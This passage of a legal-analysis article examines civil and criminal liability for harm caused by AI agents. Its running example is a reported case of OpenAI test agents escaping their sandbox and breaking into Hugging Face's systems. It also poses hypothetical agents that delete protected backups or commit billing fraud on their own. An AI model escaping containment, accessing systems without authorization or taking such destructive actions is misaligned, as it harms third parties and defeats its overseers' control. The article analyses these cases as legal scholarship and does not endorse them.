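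Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as an abnormally dangerous activity. The standard example of such an activity is blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The claimant does not need to prove carelessness or a defect, but must prove that the activity caused physical harm of the kind that makes it so dangerous. If a truck carrying dynamite hits a pedestrian and the dynamite does not explode, the pedestrian must still prove negligence.

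Judges decide whether an activity counts as abnormally dangerous, and they have not traditionally put software development in this category. The everyday use of AI weighs against including it, although only a few companies train the most capable systems. Judges would also need to be convinced that the risk stays high despite reasonable care. Weil is therefore proposing to extend the law, which legislators could also do by statute.

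Weil also proposes a way to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for. When a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Punitive damages normally require proof of malice, recklessness or something similar. Weil would drop that requirement here, which would remove one of the main places where state of mind still matters in civil cases.

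*Machines Without Principals*, an article by the law professor David Vladeck, treats existing machines as the instruments of people or companies that can be held responsible for them, but suggests that fully autonomous machines may be quite different. Strict liability would remove much of the difficulty of holding someone responsible for such machines, because the claimant would not have to trace the harm to anyone's mistake.

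### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won by arguing that an AI was responsible for its own actions, but it described an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02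 in damages and fees.

In its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to Governor Newsom, the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, compared the barred defense to a negligent dog owner's attempt to blame the dog. It argued that injured people would have no recourse if companies could use this defense, since AI has no insurance or bank account.

AB 316 still requires plaintiffs to prove every element of their claims and does not make companies strictly liable. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text protects evidence on those subjects, and according to the institute's letter, Senate amendments removed the opposition.

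In the backup case, therefore, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided to delete the files on its own. The developer could still argue that a technician deleted them before the agent started, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the hosting company was partly to blame for giving the agent too much access.

The barred argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A developer could present evidence that a model had formed an unexpected aim during training, and say that the evidence was relevant only to foreseeability. AB 316 contains no test for such cases. An own-intent claim is no longer a defense in California, but the jury could still hear much of the evidence for one. That evidence might also hurt the developer if its own researchers had seen the aim emerging.

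### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product for liability purposes, a status that is still uncertain in American courts. The directive replaces one from 1985, and member states must write its rules into their own laws. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information alone, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product.

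The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive to cover products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, rather than after that date. Older software may come under the directive later, because a product substantially changed by an update or by an AI system's continuous learning counts as newly marketed when the change is made.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm from that behavior. A developer could not escape liability just by showing that it did not intend its agent's actions.

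Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but if they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the defendant to present complex material in an understandable form. It's not clear how this would apply if a developer had encrypted a model and cut off its own researchers' access, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

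Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. One example is a product without the means to keep legally required logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

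If the claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it, the court must also presume the causal link. The presumption that could matter most for AI applies where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, despite disclosure. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

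Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. A developer might use this defense for a particular tendency in a model, but the argument would be weak if researchers had already published examples of similar behavior.

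The European Union limited these rights to natural persons (human beings). Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have claimed compensation under the directive even if it had been in force in July.

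### How far member states have got

Member states must implement the directive by December 9, 2026, and many will probably be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had draft laws and seven had taken initial steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

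Germany has since passed its law, which its parliament voted for in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps, other software and AI systems from December 9. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

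Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a state passes its law, its courts must apply the old rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as possible. The European Commission can take late states to court, but the process is slow. It starts with a letter of formal notice that gives the government two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026), which covers other late directives.

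National laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to make them nearly uniform. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, which might let claimants use the presumption when their difficulties are smaller. Finland also denies manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Businesses and lawyers at its roundtable in March warned that inconsistent laws would fragment the market and encourage litigation.

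### Wrongs that require intent

The view that liability should not depend on the AI's intent is difficult to apply to wrongs defined partly by intent. Fraud is the clearest example. In most American states, the victim must prove that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and meant the victim to rely on it. If an AI sales agent falsely tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, and nobody at the dealership knows about the conversation, it's hard to say who committed the fraud.

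One reply is that the buyer can bring other claims that do not require proof of intent. Moffatt won against Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to ask what the chatbot was trying to do. A buyer may also be able to cancel the contract because of a false statement, even if everyone at the dealership believed it.

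This reply is less convincing when an AI agent has broken into a company's computers. The claims that seem to fit best, such as trespass to the company's equipment or a civil suit under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, require intentional conduct. Negligence may not help if the company's losses are purely financial. Ayres and Balkin could answer with their presumption that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court that accepted this presumption would still use the word "intent", but it would need evidence only of what was foreseeable, not of what happened inside the model.

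The law often penalizes deliberate wrongs more heavily, and this solution would erase the difference by ascribing intent to every foreseeable harm. American copyright law, for example, allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, compared with $30,000 normally. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin avoid the problem by instead proposing a fair use defense for AI companies that took sufficient steps to reduce the risk of infringement. In a criminal trial, their presumption would probably conflict with the ban on presumed intent in *Sandstrom*. Their approach is therefore much stronger as an account of compensation than of punishment.

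### How a model's dispositions return as evidence

A claimant who does not have to prove intent may still have to prove something similar to show a defect. If the alleged defect is that a model tends to destroy whatever stands in its way, the claimant needs evidence of that tendency. Proving it would establish much of the third part of an own-intent claim, which is that the model has a lasting disposition that came from training.

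The law on animals suggests that the overlap need not be a problem. Under the traditional American rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable for harm caused by the dog's abnormally dangerous tendency if the owner knew or had reason to know of that tendency. Witnesses can testify that the dog had bitten people before, and nobody has to show that it acted out of malice or decide whether a dog can be malicious. Similarly, an expert could report that a model deleted protected files in 40 of 1,000 test runs and an alternative version did so in only two, without explaining either version's intent.

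But motive can matter again when the court considers causation. Suppose the claimant's proposed safer design labels backups more clearly. Clearer labels would have helped if the agent had mistaken the backups for temporary files, but not if it had recognized them and deleted them anyway. The developer could then use the agent's chain of thought to argue that clearer labels would have made no difference, and the outcome would depend on why the agent deleted the backups, which is the question Ayres and Balkin hoped to avoid.

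Claimants can often avoid disputes about an AI's motive by choosing a simpler theory. If an agent deleted backups, for example, a claimant can argue that it should not have had permission to delete them, since without permission it could not have done so whatever its motive. In the Hugging Face case, a claim that OpenAI should have closed the test environment's route to the internet would need much less evidence about motive than a claim that it had trained the model badly. This is the best practical argument for making liability independent of intent, although it works only where some barrier outside the model would have prevented the harm.

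### The cost to careful developers

Strict liability makes even the most careful developer pay for the accidents it causes. In the earlier example, a developer that spends $1 million a year on containment still has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 million accident, or $1 million of expected harm a year. Strict liability shifts that loss to the developer from the victims, who would bear it under negligence law.

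Supporters see this as an advantage. If the system earns the developer only $500,000 a year after the cost of containment, the harm it causes exceeds those earnings, and strict liability, unlike negligence law, gives the developer a reason to shut it down. A careful developer would still be better off than a careless one, because it would pay for fewer accidents and insurers could charge it less.

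The objection is strongest where a system benefits people who do not pay for it. If the same system also gave the public $2 million a year in benefits, such as medical discoveries that anyone could use, society would gain $1.5 million a year from keeping it, but strict liability would still make the developer lose money. Small companies might also find it harder than large ones to buy insurance against rare but enormous losses.

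Under product liability law, a company pays only if its product was defective. Weil's proposal is also limited, because it would apply strict liability only to harm that occurs because developers cannot reliably predict or control their advanced systems. A careful developer would not automatically pay for every accident involving its model. But a victim relying on this rule might have to prove that the harm resulted from the model's misalignment and not, for example, from a user's badly worded instruction. Courts that narrow strict liability to protect careful developers are therefore likely to need more evidence about the AI's own dispositions.

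## The view that the intent that counts is that of people and companies

Objective standards of care can determine who pays for the harm an AI system causes, but they are poorly suited to punishment because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. On the traditional view, a court has to look for that guilty mind in the people who built, tested or used the system, or in the company they worked for.

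Supporters of this view argue from the purposes of punishment. A conviction condemns someone's choice and warns others against making it. As far as anyone knows, neither condemnation nor warning has that effect on a program. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack without any trial, and a verdict against the model would have added nothing. The people who decide how to train, test and deploy a model can change those decisions if they fear prosecution. Prosecutors can also read those people's emails and question them under oath.

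The US Justice Department has taken a similar position on software developers. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." According to Just Security, Galeotti was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency but described the law as technology neutral.

### Acting through an innocent agent

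A person who uses someone else to commit a crime can be guilty of it even if the other person is innocent. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

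Lawyers call the nurse and the boy innocent agents. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out a crime, if the defendant has the state of mind the crime requires. Since an AI system is not a person, a court might prefer to treat it as a tool, like a lock pick, but the result is the same. A thief who tells an AI agent to steal a rival's customer list is guilty of the break-in even if the agent uses a method the thief had never heard of. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, reaches the same conclusion about users who direct an agent to hack.

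Intent is harder to prove when the instructions are vague. If a manager tells an agent to find out a rival's prices "whatever it takes", the prosecution has to prove that the manager meant the agent to break into the rival's computers, or at least knew that it would, depending on the crime. Willful blindness can sometimes substitute for knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who suspected that the agent was breaking into computers and switched off its logs might meet that test, but one who never thought about the danger would not.

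### When no employee intended the crime

An article on Mondaq imagines a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximize receipts and obey the law. After a few months, the agent starts using false billing codes that increase the payments. Health care fraud requires someone to have acted "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital did. The staff may have been negligent not to notice, but negligence is not enough for this crime.

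The hospital would probably escape conviction too. American companies can commit crimes because the Supreme Court held in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909) that a company is liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The railroad's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favored shippers. But the rule attributes a human being's guilty mind to the company, so some human being must have had a guilty mind. A federal appeals court wrote in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2009), a civil racketeering case against tobacco companies, that a company's intent "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

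Some rules of attribution are narrower still. For many serious crimes, the Model Penal Code holds a company liable only if its board or a senior manager took part in the offense, authorized it or recklessly tolerated it. Under English law, a company's guilt traditionally depended on the guilt of its "directing mind", meaning its most senior people, though Parliament began to widen that rule in 2023.

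Just Security's guide suggests that courts may one day ask whether an AI acted within the scope of its "employment". On the traditional view, this would not help the prosecution, because the AI is neither an employee nor a legal person and so has no guilty mind for the law to attribute to the company. A court that used the AI's own intent would be adopting Gervais and Nay's theory.

A manager who later notices the false codes and leaves the agent running knows about the fraud from then on, and a jury could attribute that knowledge to the hospital. The gap is therefore widest for the first incident, before anyone knows what the agent is doing.

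### Adding up what employees know

In the 1980s, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals, although banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. It argued that no single employee had known enough to be guilty. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all.

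In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a jury's conviction of the bank on 31 counts. The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine.

It seems well suited to a company with many teams, such as OpenAI. Different staff saw the warning signs in May and June, and the people who ran the test presumably knew that the filters against hacking were off. Put together, these facts suggest that OpenAI knew its agents could get out of their sandboxes and do damage once out.

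A court can add up what different employees knew, but it cannot combine their innocent states of mind into an intention, which is what a prosecutor would need most. The bank's employees had all the necessary facts between them, whereas the public evidence does not show that anyone knew during the attack that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, let alone wanted them there.

Even the judge in the bank's case instructed jurors separately on willfulness, which required them to find either that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank as an organization had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. Other courts have doubted the collective knowledge doctrine altogether. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the government use it to prove knowledge under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud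 on the government. In a case about AI, collective knowledge might help to show that a company ignored a risk, but it does not prove intent where a crime requires it.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Its several offenses differ in ways that matter a great deal when an AI system does the hacking.

| Offense | State of mind about the access | What else the prosecution must prove |
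|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | The defendant obtained information |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing, with intent to defraud | The access furthered the fraud and the defendant obtained something of value |
| Sending damaging code, (a)(5)(A) | No access required, but the defendant must knowingly send the code | The defendant intended to cause damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | The defendant was reckless about causing damage |
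| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | The access caused damage and loss, even if the defendant did not foresee them |

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues that the reckless-damage offense could reach a company that disables a capable model's safeguards but leaves it connected to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and a company that carelessly lets an agent escape has not obviously done that. When Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act in 1986, a Senate committee explained that the access had to be the person's "conscious objective".

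### A program that spread further than its author meant

The closest historical precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the internet in November 1988. Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak computer security was, and he designed the program to use little computing power. The program checked each computer for an existing copy, to avoid running too many on one machine. Since an administrator could block the program by making a machine falsely report a copy, Morris had it copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported one.

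Morris badly underestimated how often the program would run this check on the same machine. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities slowed down or crashed. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The version of the Act then in force punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused damage. Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court held that intent to access the computers without authorization was enough. Morris had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, so his conviction stood even though he had not meant to crash them.

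Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* in support of liability for AI companies, because the program spread without further direction from its creator. But Morris built it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built a test in which each agent was supposed to attack a piece of software inside a sandbox. Prosecutors can therefore use *Morris* when the damage was unintended, but not when the access itself was.

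The same problem affects another case they cite, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let owners pursue a claim that a remote software update had damaged their cars. Porsche may not have wanted to damage the cars, but it certainly meant to send the update.

### Applying the Act to the Hugging Face break-in

Most of the physical facts are easy to prove. The agents had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's production machines or to download its private code. The machines were "protected" computers, a term that covers almost any machine connected to the internet. The agents were working on OpenAI's test, and no outside user had directed them.

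The evidence of damage is good but open to dispute. The Act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying files may not qualify, but tampering with production systems probably does. Loss is separate and includes the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. A civil plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which would be a low threshold for an attack of this size.

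There is no proof that a person intended the access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a Justice Department policy that requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. OpenAI did not suspect its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that the Act as it stands would not be the law to look to for a charge.

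There is more evidence of recklessness. OpenAI resumed testing in July with the filters off, despite the earlier warnings. Its defense would be that the agents were supposed to have no internet access and that the on-call responders had seen no need to stop the June run. A jury would have to decide whether particular employees recognized a substantial risk and went ahead anyway, or failed to see how serious it was. But under the reckless-damage offense, this question matters only if the prosecution first proves intentional access.

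Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after the second, third or fourth break-in, a company can no longer say it did not know its agents could do this. The argument is stronger when a company runs many agents. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in, a company that launches 50,000 independent runs has a better than 99% chance of at least one break-in.

Such a company might be practically certain that some agent would break in somewhere, just as a firm that builds skyscrapers may be practically certain that some worker will get hurt. But courts rarely treat such statistical knowledge as an intention to cause the particular injury, and it is even further from the "conscious objective" that the Senate committee had in mind. Kajunju's argument supports a finding of recklessness much better than a finding of intent. It is also stronger for later incidents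 than for the one in July, when OpenAI had seen warning signs but may not have known of any outside break-in.

Victims can also sue under the Act, but they too must prove an intentional or knowing violation. Congress also barred civil suits under the Act for negligent software design. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue over the incident, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

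Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has also sued under California law, filing in San Francisco on September 29. It wants an order barring OpenAI, including its agents, from accessing computers without authorization, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

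The complaint states that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". This is easier to argue under California's anti-hacking statute than under the federal one, because California's also covers people who cause a computer to be accessed. But the main offenses still require the defendant to have acted knowingly. The complaint also relies on AB 316, which stops a company from blaming its AI but does not remove that requirement.

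### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

On August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, became the first appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store, tried to block it, and then sued. In March, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit canceled that order.

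Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The user's browser carries out these instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not.

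The Assistant could not have accessed them either. The Act punishes "whoever" does so, and the court held that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to the law firm WSGR, Perplexity had also argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the user. The court did not need to rule on that argument to decide the appeal, because it had already found that Perplexity did not access anything.

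The judges also worried that ordinary users might face criminal liability under Amazon's reading of the Act. They relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and only under the federal Act and its California counterpart. It left open claims in tort or contract. According to Cooley's summary, the result could be different for an agent with greater autonomy or more direct contact with a website's servers. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable when its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

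This decision would help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, because no shopper's browser connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. If the agents were tools, a prosecutor could argue that the company running them used them to gain access. The court did not decide that question, or whether someone can intentionally access a computer through a tool that does something its user never wanted.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

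British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorized. The person doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind, so someone who told an agent to break in wherever it could would be guilty. But the section doesn't cover someone who merely failed to contain an agent, because it requires intent.

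*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, therefore asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause serious harm online. It does not discuss section 3 of the Act, which already makes it a crime to do or cause an unauthorized act while reckless about whether it will impair a computer. But the person must also know at the time that the act is unauthorized. Section 3ZA, a more serious offense that Parliament added in 2015, also requires this knowledge. It covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security.

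A British prosecutor would have much the same problem as an American one. Although recklessness about the damage can be enough, the prosecutor would have to prove more than recklessness about whether an agent would break in at all.

### Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI

A gunman killed two people and injured five others at Florida State University in April 2025. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats of harm, and charts of its leadership.

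According to Uthmeier, the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked the chatbot what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that, according to the company, the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. OpenAI also said that it shared information about the account with the police after the shooting.

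Uthmeier's remark about murder charges omits that a person who answered Ikner's questions would be guilty of murder only with the required state of mind. A gun-shop clerk who explained which ammunition fits a pistol, with no idea what the customer was planning, would have committed no crime. ChatGPT also cannot be charged, because it is not a legal person. Uthmeier acknowledged that the investigation was in uncharted territory and that he was not sure whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

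The criminal investigation was still under way in September, when Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reports that the state made a further filing late that month in its separate civil suit against OpenAI. Uthmeier had announced no criminal charges against the company by then.

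### Why helping a crime requires intent to help

Uthmeier's office relies on the rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Because the penalty can be severe, the rule normally applies only to people who mean to help. Florida judges tell jurors that the defendant must have had a conscious intent that the crime be committed. Without this requirement, every business that sells knives, cars or phone service would risk prosecution, since all of them know some customers will use their products for crimes.

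The federal rule is similar. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it. A person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it in advance usually meets this test. But the Court expressly did not decide whether this applies to a gun store owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorist groups' use of social media, the Court held that providing a generic service, even to people known to be misusing it, was not enough.

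Just Security's guide compares two prosecutions to show when providing a service to lawbreakers becomes a crime. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

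OpenAI looks much more like FedEx, based on what is publicly known. It offers the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom use it for something else. To convict the company of aiding murder, prosecutors would need evidence that someone there wanted to help Ikner, or at least people like him. Failing to detect his plans would not be enough, nor would knowing in general that some users are violent.

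Uthmeier has described a different theory, saying that people should be held accountable if they knew such events might happen and "still turned to profit". That describes recklessness, and would fit better with a charge of manslaughter, which in Florida can rest on a reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would then have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, even though Ikner's alleged decision to shoot came between the two.

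Aiding and abetting does not fit the Hugging Face break-in, because a person can only aid a crime that someone else commits, and on the traditional view an AI agent cannot commit one.

### Whether autonomy lets companies escape

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued against the traditional view at a Senate hearing in September. Johnson reports that Ohm told senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident, the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The replacement supplies the only missing element, a person who meant to break in.

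Ayres and Balkin's worry about companies that replace employees with software also applies to criminal law. A company can be guilty if an employee breaks into a competitor's network for its benefit, but may not be if an AI agent does so unprompted. The hospital in Mondaq's example might have to repay the money and could face civil penalties, but it would avoid a conviction.

Defenders of the traditional view can answer that crimes of recklessness already cover people who ignore a known danger. The California case of *People v. Knoller* (2007) concerned Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbor. She had been warned repeatedly, and the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other animals about 30 times. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and prosecutors did not have to prove what the dogs intended. The state's Supreme Court explained that the charge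 required her to have known she was endangering someone's life, but not to have wanted anyone dead.

Prosecutors have done less well against companies. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, but a jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. Both cases suggest that jurors and prosecutors want evidence that identifiable people chose to ignore a specific danger.

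The crimes themselves also leave a gap. The Model Penal Code's offense of reckless endangerment applies only to conduct that puts someone in danger of death or serious injury, so it would not cover an ordinary break-in at a software company. Legislators would have to create a new offense or change the state of mind that existing ones require. Mondaq's article suggests lowering that requirement to negligence or gross negligence for some crimes. It also suggests extending a doctrine from food and drug law under which senior officers can be guilty of minor offenses they had the power to prevent, even if they knew nothing about them.

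Uthmeier's proposal would target companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that this could include companies with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, compensation for victims and court-ordered monitoring. Uthmeier's office did not release the full wording. The wording will matter because, if a company's guilt depends on whether its chatbot "broke the law", a court may have to decide what state of mind the chatbot had, a question that the traditional view avoids.

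An offense of recklessly releasing or testing a dangerous system would not have this problem, and no expert would need to explain the agents' motives. The prosecution would have to prove that people at the company knew of a substantial risk that the system would break into other computers, that they unjustifiably disregarded it, and that a break-in followed. In a case like OpenAI's, the main evidence would be the June 27 security alert, what staff understood about it, and the decision to resume testing on July 7.

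Such an offense could discourage companies from looking for danger, since a written warning that nobody acted on would be the best evidence against them. Cohen and colleagues, however, advise companies to document their risk assessments, because a careful record can be an effective defense. Legislators could strengthen that incentive by requiring companies to investigate and report escapes. If a company ignored that duty, prosecutors could rely on its flagrant indifference, much as in the Bank of New England case, without having to find an employee who wanted the break-in to happen.

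## The view that an AI's conduct can itself be found intentional

An offense of recklessness would punish people for ignoring a danger, but the law would still treat the Hugging Face break-in as something nobody did on purpose. Gervais and Nay argue that in many civil cases a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the company that deployed the system. Other writers have tried to define intent in a way that fits software, and a few have considered putting the AI itself on trial.

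### Intent without a mind

In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed a paper agreeing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behavior would have convinced a reasonable buyer that he was serious. American statutes on electronic commerce go further and let software make a binding contract that no human has looked at. The intent comes from a company's decision to use the software for buying and selling.

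An employer may also have to pay for a lie that a salesperson told to close a deal, even if the employer never wanted anyone to lie. Gervais and Nay conclude from such rules that intent is a tool for deciding who bears the consequences of an act. A court should therefore consider whether treating an AI's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule, which it could do for a contract but not for a crime.

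This argument is convincing for contracts, where private thoughts have never mattered much. It is less convincing for fraud or trespass, because inferring a state of mind from behavior is different from not requiring one. A jury that infers a man's purpose from the can of gasoline he bought still believes that he had the purpose, and if it doubted this, it would have to acquit him of a crime that requires purpose.

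When courts attribute intent to a company, that intent was normally an employee's. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that an agent in the legal sense is a person who has agreed to act for another, so an AI "agent" does not qualify. A court that held a company liable for its AI's intent would be extending the rules about employees by analogy.

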